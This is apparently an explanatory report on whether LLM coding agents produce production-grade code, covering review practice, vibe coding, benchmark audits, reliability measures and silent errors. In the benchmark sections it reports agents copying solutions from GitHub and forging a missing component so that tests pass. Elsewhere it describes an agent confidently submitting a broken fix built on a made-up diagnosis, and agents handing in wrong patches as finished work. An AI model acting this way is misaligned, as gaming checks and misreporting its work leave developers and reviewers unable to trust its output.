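# Can large language models write production-grade code reliably, and how should people check it?

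## What does production-grade mean, and how is code normally checked?

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and code, and produces new text or code in response to a written request. Programming tools based on LLMs went on sale in the early 2020s, and by 2026 they did much of the programming work. On GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, coding agents (LLMs that can also edit files and run programs) started more than 40 percent of proposed changes in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Programmers disagree about how much of this code a person should read before other people depend on it. The disagreement centers on what finished software has to do and on checks that most large companies had in place well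 before LLMs could program.

### What production demands

Programmers call the live system that real users rely on "production." Code can run well on its author's laptop and still be far from ready for production. Suppose an online shop wants to offer a discount code worth $5. A beginner could write a program that subtracts $5 from the total. That works for a $50 order, which comes to $45, but a $3 order comes to −$2, which means the shop owes the customer money.

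Discount codes can cause problems besides negative totals. Someone may write a script that guesses thousands of codes a minute, or a customer may click twice and use one code twice. If the database that holds the codes goes down, either the discount box or the whole checkout stops working, depending on how the programmer wrote it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an account of how the company prepares services for the public, describes a checklist that covers bad input, abuse by users, backups of stored data, and the loss of something the service depends on. The checklist also covers capacity, since traffic can surge. On Christmas Eve 2011, Google's satellite-image service received 25 times its normal peak traffic because millions of children were following Santa on a map.

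Production-grade code also has to be easy for other people to change later. Bender writes in *Testing Overview* that a piece of code at Google is likely to be modified dozens of times in its lifetime, often by other teams. If the discount code calculates prices itself instead of using the shop's existing routine, the next person to change the tax rules has to update two places and may know of only one.

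Production-grade code is code fit to run for real users. It gives correct results on odd inputs as well as ordinary ones, resists attack and abuse, fits the surrounding code, and can be understood by people who did not write it. It also comes with monitoring, so that somebody notices when it fails, and with a way to undo the release. The importance of each requirement depends on how much harm a fault could do, so a script that sorts one person's photographs needs almost none of this.

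### One change, from request to users

A code change goes through much the same steps at most companies, though the details differ, and Google has described its own process at length. Suppose the shop's programmer starts work on the discount code.

The programmer edits the shop's files, and software compares the new files with the old ones to produce a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The edit comes with unit tests, small programs that each run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. Bender gives the example of a test that has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. The shop might have one test for the fifty-dollar order and another to check that the three-dollar order comes to zero. These tests run again whenever anyone changes the code, so they keep catching the mistakes somebody anticipated, but they are much worse at catching others.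 Bender also warns that running a line of code doesn't verify that it worked. A test could run the three-dollar order, check only that the program doesn't crash, and pass even though the total is minus two dollars.

Next, an automated build assembles the program from its files. In many languages this includes compiling, or translating the code into instructions for the machine. A build catches syntax errors, missing files and, in languages that check for them, calls to functions that do not exist. LLMs sometimes invent such functions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that these inventions do little harm, because an error appears as soon as anyone runs the code.

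Static analysis looks for faults without running the program. According to Google, it can find faults such as arithmetic that overflows, tests that never run, and badly formed log messages that would crash the program. Most of Google's analysers examine one function at a time, so they can miss faults that arise only when two functions interact. Google also deliberately keeps false alarms low, because programmers stop reading warnings from a tool that is often wrong.

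The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as one place for the description, the diff, the results of the automated checks and the discussion. In code review, someone other than the author examines the change. At Google, reviewers comment on the diff and the author uploads revised versions until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code and someone qualified in the house style for the programming language must also approve it, though one person often fills all these roles.

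Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to "read every line changed." It asks them to leave formatting to the tools and concentrate on whether the logic serves the business, whether the tests make sense, and whether operations running at the same time could interfere with each other. In the full sense, line-by-line review means that a person reads and understands every changed line.

Suppose the shop has a rule that discounts never apply to gift cards, but the new code ignores it and no test checks for it. This is a silent error, a fault that causes no crash, failed test or warning when the code is first run. A reviewer who knows the rule may well spot the omission, but otherwise they have little chance, however carefully they read. Google values review less for catching bugs than for checking that other engineers can understand the change, now and as the codebase grows.

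After approval, the author merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared code, and the tests run again in case it doesn't work with other recent changes. For example, while the discount code was under review, a colleague may have changed the way the shop stores prices, from dollars to cents. Each change passes its own tests, but together they turn a five-dollar discount into a five-cent one. Tannenbaum writes in *Continuous Integration* that problems of this kind happen most days at Google, and that running every test before merging would make programmers wait too long. Most teams there run the quick, dependable tests first and leave larger ones until after the merge.

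Automated tools then package the merged code with its settings into a release candidate, which passes through a series of test environments. Google still assumes that every new release may contain bugs (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*), so the release goes out in stages. In the first stage, called a canary, a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a bad release that fails on 20 percent of requests. If it goes to everybody, 20 percent of all requests fail. If it goes to 5 percent of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent, and the team can roll back before most users notice.

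A canary is good at revealing faults that appear only under real traffic, such as a discount-code lookup that is quick in testing but very slow during a sale. But it can reveal only what the team measures, which is usually failed requests and slow ones. The gift-card mistake produces a wrong total quickly and in the correct format, so it would pass the canary and every check before it. A fault that reaches production undetected is called an escaped error, and the shop would probably learn of this one from its accountant.

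Tannenbaum calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth". No layer has to be perfect, but it matters which layer finds a bug, because a bug costs much more the later someone catches it.

### From completing lines to finishing tasks

An LLM writes code as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token xₜ given the request and all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in real text and code. Developers then usually train it further on tasks that a computer can score, for instance by running tests on the answer.

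Because a model usually chooses tokens partly by chance, the same request can produce different programs each time. Generating code token by token also doesn't involve running it. The model has learned from a great deal of tidy code, so it produces code with sensible names and helpful comments whether or not the logic is right.

Code editors offered some help long before this. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which dates from 1996, could suggest the names of existing functions but could not write anything new (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding*). That changed in 2021 with Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. GitHub (2021) built Codex into Copilot, an editing tool that suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. The suggestions were short and programmers had to accept them one at a time, so they read at least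 some of the code.

From 2023, editors such as Cursor let people describe a change in ordinary language and then look over the result. Coding agents went further. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as an LLM in a loop that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, takes in the results, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released an agent called Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could edit files, write and run tests, and send finished code to GitHub. Three months later GitHub introduced an agent that takes a written task, works on it in the background and submits a pull request. GitHub kept its existing safeguards, so the developer who requests the work cannot approve it.

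In four years, the work that a person delegates to a model grew from a line of code to a complete pull request. In an extreme case, Michels and colleagues describe the developer Peter Steinberger running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they write. Agents also do some of the checking before a person sees the diff. An agent runs the build and the unit tests, often having written the tests too, and fixes what fails. This removes most of the errors that break the build or fail a test, but errors that cause no visible failure remain. The reviewer can no longer ask the author what they had in mind.

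### Vibe coding

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a way of programming that he called vibe coding. He asked an LLM for changes, accepted all of them and pasted any error messages back in until they went away. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He recommended the practice for throwaway weekend projects, but people soon applied the name to any use of an LLM for programming. In response, Willison (2025) argued in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that the term means building software without reviewing the code that the LLM writes. If a programmer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain how it works, Willison considers that ordinary software development, even if an LLM wrote all of it. His own rule for production was never to commit code that he could not explain to somebody else.

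The line between vibe coding and professional development depends on whether a person is accountable for the result. Willison was happy to see people vibe code tools for their own use, where a bug harms only them. In *Vibe engineering*, he later proposed that name for the professional counterpart, which he calls a harder and more sophisticated way to build production software.

The distinction has become hard to maintain, even for Willison, who drew it. By May 2026 he no longer read every line that agents wrote for his production systems. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that this makes him uncomfortable. His best defence is a comparison with large companies, where a programmer who uses another team's image-resizing service reads its documentation and looks at its code only when something goes wrong. The comparison is fair up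 to a point, but the other team has a reputation to lose, whereas an agent, as Willison concedes, has none and cannot be held accountable.

### Three claims and a rival view

The cautious position is that a human should stay in the loop, meaning that a person must understand and approve the work before it takes effect. This position combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

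**Generated code needs line-by-line review and unit tests before use.** The reasoning is that builds and static analysis catch the obvious mistakes but miss those that only an informed reader or a well-chosen test will find. This holds only if reading catches a useful share of what those tools miss, without taking more effort than people will actually put in. Willison, who defends reviewing LLM code, thinks even this is too little, because neither careful review nor a full set of tests proves that code does the right thing. He thinks somebody also has to run the program and watch it work.

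**Partial reliability is dangerous because it encourages trust.** People stay alert when a tool fails half the time, but they tend to monitor it less carefully once it proves usually right, which is called automation complacency. Willison writes from his own experience that each time an agent gets something right unwatched, the risk grows that he will trust it at the wrong moment. This implies that a better model could leave a company with worse software if people's attention fell faster than the model's error rate.

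**Working in small chunks reduces unnoticed errors.** Software companies favour small changes. Google prefers small releases because they are easier to undo, and GitHub lets programmers split a large change into a chain of smaller pull requests. But a reader can still miss a fault in a change that is easy to undo. Some faults, like the clash between dollars and cents, lie in how the chunks fit together.

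If people cannot keep their attention on code that is nearly always right, they make poor inspectors of it. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, holds a similar view. He argues that an agent can write hundreds of plausible lines whose faults cannot be seen by reading them. Human reviewers approve the lines because they look right and the tests pass, while the queue of unread changes grows as agents write faster. The review delays the work and gives the company only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus would instead have independent agents review the code and call in a person when they report uncertainty or when a change crosses an agreed threshold of risk.

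Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. He wants to end compulsory human review of everything else, meaning the bug fixes, updates and small features that make up most of the work. The two sides therefore disagree about routine changes, and about how to tell that a change is routine before someone has read it.

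## How often do current models write code that could be merged?

In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97 percent of 642 programming tasks. The same autumn, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 100 other tasks, and only 23 percent of its attempts met every requirement. Both are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They differ in how hard the tasks are, how much detail the request includes and what counts as success, and these differences affect the score far more than the choice among leading models does.

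### How hidden tests grade a patch

Most coding benchmarks copy the design of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. SWE-bench uses issues (bug reports and requests) that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. For each issue, it includes the text, the project's code from before the fix, and the tests that came with the human programmer's pull request. The model gets the text and the old code and has to produce a patch, which is a set of code changes that a computer can apply to the project.

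OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's two sets of tests, which the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

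In the online shop example, a $5 discount code turned a $3 order into −$2. A hidden test might check that the order now comes to zero, while a regression test checks that a $50 order still comes to $45. A patch that sets every discounted total to zero would pass the first and fail the second. Another patch could pass both but duplicate the shop's price calculation instead of reusing it. Hidden tests only run the code, so they can't measure how well it is written. Like all tests, they also cover only the cases that someone anticipated.

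### What maintainers would accept

A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes go in. In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches that had already passed the hidden tests. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that OpenAI had screened for quality. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

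Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same kind of task and that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who were not told which patches came from people, accepted 68 percent of the human ones. The researchers used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches were accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent.

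On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The human baseline comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error could put the true rate anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. Even at 55 percent, the study's averages would still leave a gap of about 16 points.

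The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved mostly by producing working but poor-quality code where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably messier code than the Anthropic models.

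Estimates of how large a task a model can handle also depend on whether tests or maintainers judge the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers accepted its code half the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. These figures are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, but the researchers were confident that the tests greatly overstated the length of task the model could handle. They were much less sure whether maintainers' acceptance was also improving more slowly than test scores. The data suggested it was, but the difference became too small to distinguish from noise when they looked only at models that had been the best available when they were released.

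The researchers did not conclude that these models cannot write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after reading the reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked on old issues without their usual automated checks. They did agree to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The biggest limitation now is that the newest model tested dates from 2025, and the models that lead the late-2026 benchmarks are considerably stronger.

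### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI investigated whether flaws in the benchmark explained the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks, or about 82. Because OpenAI had deliberately selected difficult tasks, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, of which the 82 tasks make up about a sixth.

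The most common flaw was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. The tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, load a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solved the problem with a function called anything else would fail before the tests reached its logic. Other tests checked for work that nobody had requested. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

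Unlike these flaws, which make models look worse than they are, memorization inflates their scores. The projects and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data. When OpenAI had one model question others about the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and recited details of the task and its solution, including the line numbers of the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, depended on a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not name. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from Django's later release notes.

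In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 34.1 percent broken. Some tasks had tests that barely checked the requested feature, so incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored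 histories.

Companies use these scores to choose tools. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with an audit trail that covers flawed tasks, leaked solutions and hidden requirements. He points out that OpenAI published its conclusions in both cases but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without the bad tasks.

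Dan and colleagues tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, and the team fixed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. One task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instruction didn't tell agents to remove the ".app" ending, so they reasonably answered "Sample.app". After the team clarified this in the instruction, all five systems it compared on the task solved it. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task using only the new text.

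The team also cut off the agents' internet access because one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. Some agents that could not download a missing software component forged one. The forged component passed the tests on the agent's own machine, so the team now grades every patch on a clean copy.

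On the 642 tasks that remained, 11 systems scored between 87.2 and 99.4 percent. The best, Claude Opus 5, failed four tasks. This is strong evidence that a current agent can carry out a complete and accurate request, at least in well-known open-source projects. It isn't conclusive, because the solutions were public before these models existed, and disconnecting a model from the internet does not remove what it learned in training.

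### Scores under stricter grading

Real requests are rarely complete. Some leave out details that nobody could fairly be expected to know, such as the name of a function that exists only in someone else's solution. Others leave out requirements that a careful programmer would find in the existing code and follow, such as the shop's rule about gift cards. Several benchmarks from 2026 deliberately include requirements of this second kind, and some also grade how well the code is written.

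A model's score can fall sharply when code quality counts as well as behavior. Senior SWE-Bench, made by the data company Snorkel AI, reports how often a model's patch passes tests of its behavior and how often it also avoids bloat and follows the codebase's conventions. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1 percent of tasks on the first measure and 34.7 percent on the stricter one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 34.7 percent on the stricter measure, or 33 tasks each, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three models. Two other models judge the quality, so the stricter scores depend partly on their judgment, though Snorkel had compared its judging with that of human experts.

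*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Every model they tried would have passed 60 to 80 percent of those tasks if judged by tests alone. Scores fell by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points when graders also checked whether the duplicated code was gone and whether the model had cleaned up after itself. An agent can leave a refactoring half done and still pass the tests, because the program behaves as it did before. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

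In October 2026 the company Cognition released a benchmark in which maintainers wrote the grading criteria. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). Some criteria test whether an agent can work out what the request doesn't state. For example, a request may point to a bug in one part of the program when a neighboring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent, Grok 4.7 scored 28.6 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3 percent.

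The 45.5 percent figure is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Each solution earns points on a weighted list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, meaning one that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, defines a separate pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocking criterion. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the score and notes that Cognition reports the pass rate elsewhere. The pass rate is always at least as high as the score, because a solution that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others. If such solutions earned 90 percent of the available points on average, a score of 45.5 would mean that about half of all solutions had cleared every blocking criterion.

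The standard may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding overlooked cases in the originals. One merged change contained a security hole. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure this work.

Vrdoljak and colleagues at the freelance-engineering company Toptal published the hardest of these tests in November. Engineers who knew a codebase well wrote requests for changes that nobody had ever published. Half the requests were under 148 words, while the typical solution changed 471 lines. The agents worked offline and could not ask questions. Automatic checks did most of the grading. They gave partial credit, capped the score if an essential part was missing, and gave zero for certain offenses,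 such as tampering with the project's own tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of 67.3 percent of the credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6 percent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra on 23.4 percent, and none of the five other models on more than 8.6 percent. The typical attempt by a leading model was therefore mostly finished but had something missing. That could save a programmer a lot of work, but someone has to find out what is missing. The 100 tasks were chosen because they were difficult for the best models, so these percentages are not success rates for everyday work.

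All of these benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on open-source projects. Most commercial code is private, so it isn't in models' training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks built on code licensed from companies. One task concerns a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the rejection and still issue the invoice.

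Eight systems each tried the ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8 percent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 31.2 percent. The ranking means little because, with only ten tasks, one unusually hard or easy task can move a score by ten points. But the leading models scored so much higher on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro that the small sample is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

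GPT-6 Astra took four of these tests, with somewhat different tools and settings in each.

| Benchmark | What the figure measures | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues | Tasks in which every hidden test passed, after repair of the instructions | 96.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition | Average mark, with zero for any blocking fault | 42.8% |
| Real-SWE, Specific Labs | Successful attempts on private company code | 33.8% |
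| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues | Attempts that met every criterion, on tasks chosen for difficulty | 23.4% |

OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on the company's own work, which avoids having to invent realistic tasks, and published the figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. Agents working without human help finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They managed 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Finishing a research task is not the same as getting code merged, and some of these tasks involve little code. Still, the wide variation between kinds of task suggests that a team should measure agents on its own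 work before deciding which tasks to hand over.

Results from older models can mislead in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 212 real changes to eight C projects and found success rates from 0 to 60 percent, depending on the project. Most of the changes were tiny, typically 4 to 15 lines. Although the paper appeared in April 2026, it tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and two small models that can run on a programmer's own machine. Each model had one attempt and could not compile or run its code. Several failures were calls to functions that did not exist, which a coding agent would have caught the first time it built the code. The study fairly represents asking an older chatbot for a fix and pasting in the answer, but it is little evidence of what a coding agent could do by the end of 2026.

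### One success or several in a row

A model can write different programs for the same request, so you can't tell from a single percentage whether it would succeed again. Researchers use three measures. If p is the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds, pass@1 is p. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, is pᵏ. Researchers calculate these for each task in a benchmark and average them across tasks.

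Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 90 percent. The first has a 90 percent chance of success on every task. If it attempts a task five times, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, although it is almost certain to succeed at least once. The second model always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. On a randomly chosen task, its chance of five successes in a row and its chance of at least one success are both 90 percent, because repeating a task never changes the result.

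If a team gives either model five different tasks picked at random, the chance that all five will come out right is 59 percent. The first model can fail today on a request it handled correctly yesterday, and the team can't predict the failure from the request. The second model's failures depend on the task, so with experience the team may learn which kind of work to do themselves.

Real models fall between these extremes. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each model three times on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.5 percent and succeeded all three times on 29.2 percent of tasks. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 8 percent of them, so success depends heavily on the task. Luck also matters, because a third of its successes came on tasks that it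 also failed at least once.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, was less consistent than GPT-6 Astra. In five attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. About two thirds of Opus 5.5's fully successful attempts were on tasks where it did not earn full credit every time, compared with a little over a third for GPT-6 Astra. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 suits someone who can generate several versions and check them, while GPT-6 Astra suits someone who needs the first version to be right.

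The gap also appears in scientific programming. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how objects bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Each model attempted each task five times, and the researchers used every possible group of three attempts to estimate the chances for three attempts. If a model succeeds three times out of five, its pass@1 is 60 percent. Its pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 100 percent, because there are only two failures and so every group of three includes a success. Its pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 10 percent, because only one of the ten possible groups consists entirely of successes.

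Claude Opus 5, working in a simple agent that let it run and revise its code, scored 96.5 percent on pass@3 and 77.1 percent on pass^3. A pair of agents did best, scoring 97.6 percent on pass@3 and 88.8 percent on pass^3. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing how it was written and decided when to submit it. The pair was barely more likely than Opus 5 to get a task right at least once in three attempts, but much more likely to get it right all three times. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and 17 tasks are too few to support firm conclusions.

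Running and revising code did not always make a model more dependable. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it raised the share of tasks where at least one of three programs was correct (pass@3) from 70.6 to 80.6 percent, while the share where all three were correct (pass^3) stayed at about 38 percent. Pass@3 is useful to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct, but Hamdi and colleagues point out that it does not measure whether the model itself can tell.

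## What errors remain in code that appears to work?

Willison considers invented functions the least dangerous mistakes an LLM makes, because code that calls them fails as soon as it runs. But these mistakes can stay hidden in code that seldom runs. If an online shop's code for handling failed refunds calls an invented function, the mistake could go unnoticed until the first refund fails.

Current agents make few obvious mistakes. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build 400 small web applications, and 386 built and started correctly. Security scanners still reported an average of 17 possible problems per application.

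An invented package can do more damage than an invented function. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads from a public registry, where almost anyone can publish. If the agent makes up a package name and nobody has registered it, the download fails and the mistake is obvious. But if an attacker has registered it, the download succeeds and the attacker's code runs inside the shop.

### The crash that went away

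*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fix that seemed to work. The engineer had written Vendetect, a tool that reports which parts of one software project were copied from another. A developer who suspected that a new open-source tool contained their code ran Vendetect, and it crashed and printed a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the error occurred.

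The developer asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the problem to a recursive function (one that calls itself), because too many nested calls can crash a Python program. It rewrote the function as a loop, then submitted a detailed bug report and a large pull request.

The engineer found the explanation plausible, and the new code no longer crashed. But Vendetect's output was empty and its unit tests failed, because the rewrite had broken the logic. The danger Claude described did not exist, since the recursive function could never have called itself more than a few times.

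The engineer went back to the old code and found the real cause within minutes. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. Macs normally treat such names as identical, so Git, which Vendetect uses to read a project's history, reported an error. Vendetect had passed the error on correctly, but the stack trace made it hard to notice, so the only fix needed was a clearer message.

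Anyone who checked only that the crash was gone would have accepted the fix. The developer might then have taken an empty report to mean that nobody had copied their code. In this case the existing tests exposed the mistake, so running them before submitting the pull request would have caught it.

Ordinary tests can easily miss a smaller error described in the same article. The engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python, and all three wrote the obvious translation without mentioning that the two languages handle large numbers differently. In C, this kind of number has a maximum, and what happens beyond it is undefined, so the number might wrap around to a negative value or the program might crash. In Python, the number keeps growing. Most people would prefer the Python behavior, but a program that relied on the number wrapping around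 would now give wrong results.

### Wrong in the same way every time

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how often agents submit wrong answers as finished work. Four models each tried 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, using the same simple agent software. Mehta counted a task as a "silent semantic failure" for a model when it submitted a patch on all five attempts and none passed the hidden tests.

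| Model | Attempts that produced a patch | Attempts that passed the tests | Tasks with a silent semantic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Gemini had the fewest silent failures partly because it often ran out of steps without submitting anything. These runs waste money, but they are easy to recognize as failures.

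Good tests for the task would reveal these silent failures. Mehta had the benchmark's hidden tests, but a company that asks for a new feature usually has nothing equivalent. Running the agent again may not reveal them, because the wrong patches for a task tended to resemble one another. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was converting a certain kind of table column without telling the user, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. On all five attempts, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Comparing Claude's five answers would not have revealed the misreading, which was reasonable because libraries often warn users before they change something.

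Some of the failures may come from the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. All the models failed the same eight of Mehta's 50 tasks, and faulty tests could be the reason for some of those. But faulty tests can't explain most of GPT-5's 19 silent failures, because at least 11 were on tasks that another model solved at least once. A bigger limitation is that the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their successors would probably fail less often.

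Mehta also tested whether agents notice when there is nothing to fix, which Claude failed to do with Vendetect. For ten tasks, Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report. Every model still edited the code in 60 to 90 percent of its attempts. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug would have found that it was gone, although the report did imply that something needed changing.

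### Faults that depend on the surrounding code

Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the rest of the codebase. Suppose a shop's website and phone app each have their own copy of the discount calculation, and a customer reports a negative total on the website. If an agent fixes only the website's copy, all the website's tests will pass, but the app will still have the bug.

When an agent duplicates code, both copies work when it submits the change, so tests of behavior alone miss the duplication. Raghavendra and colleagues found this in their refactoring tests.

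An agent can also ignore a project's conventions without breaking anything. The shop might require every function that changes an order to record who made the change. A new refund function that skips this step would still refund the right amount, and people might notice the omission only when an auditor asked who had approved a refund. Snorkel's stricter standard includes faults of this kind, and Claude Opus 5 scored much lower on it than when judged on behavior alone.

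Agents can also err by following existing code too closely. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws from similar code nearby. They chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where the original code had once contained a memory-safety flaw, such as a missing check that the program stays within the bounds of its data. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description.

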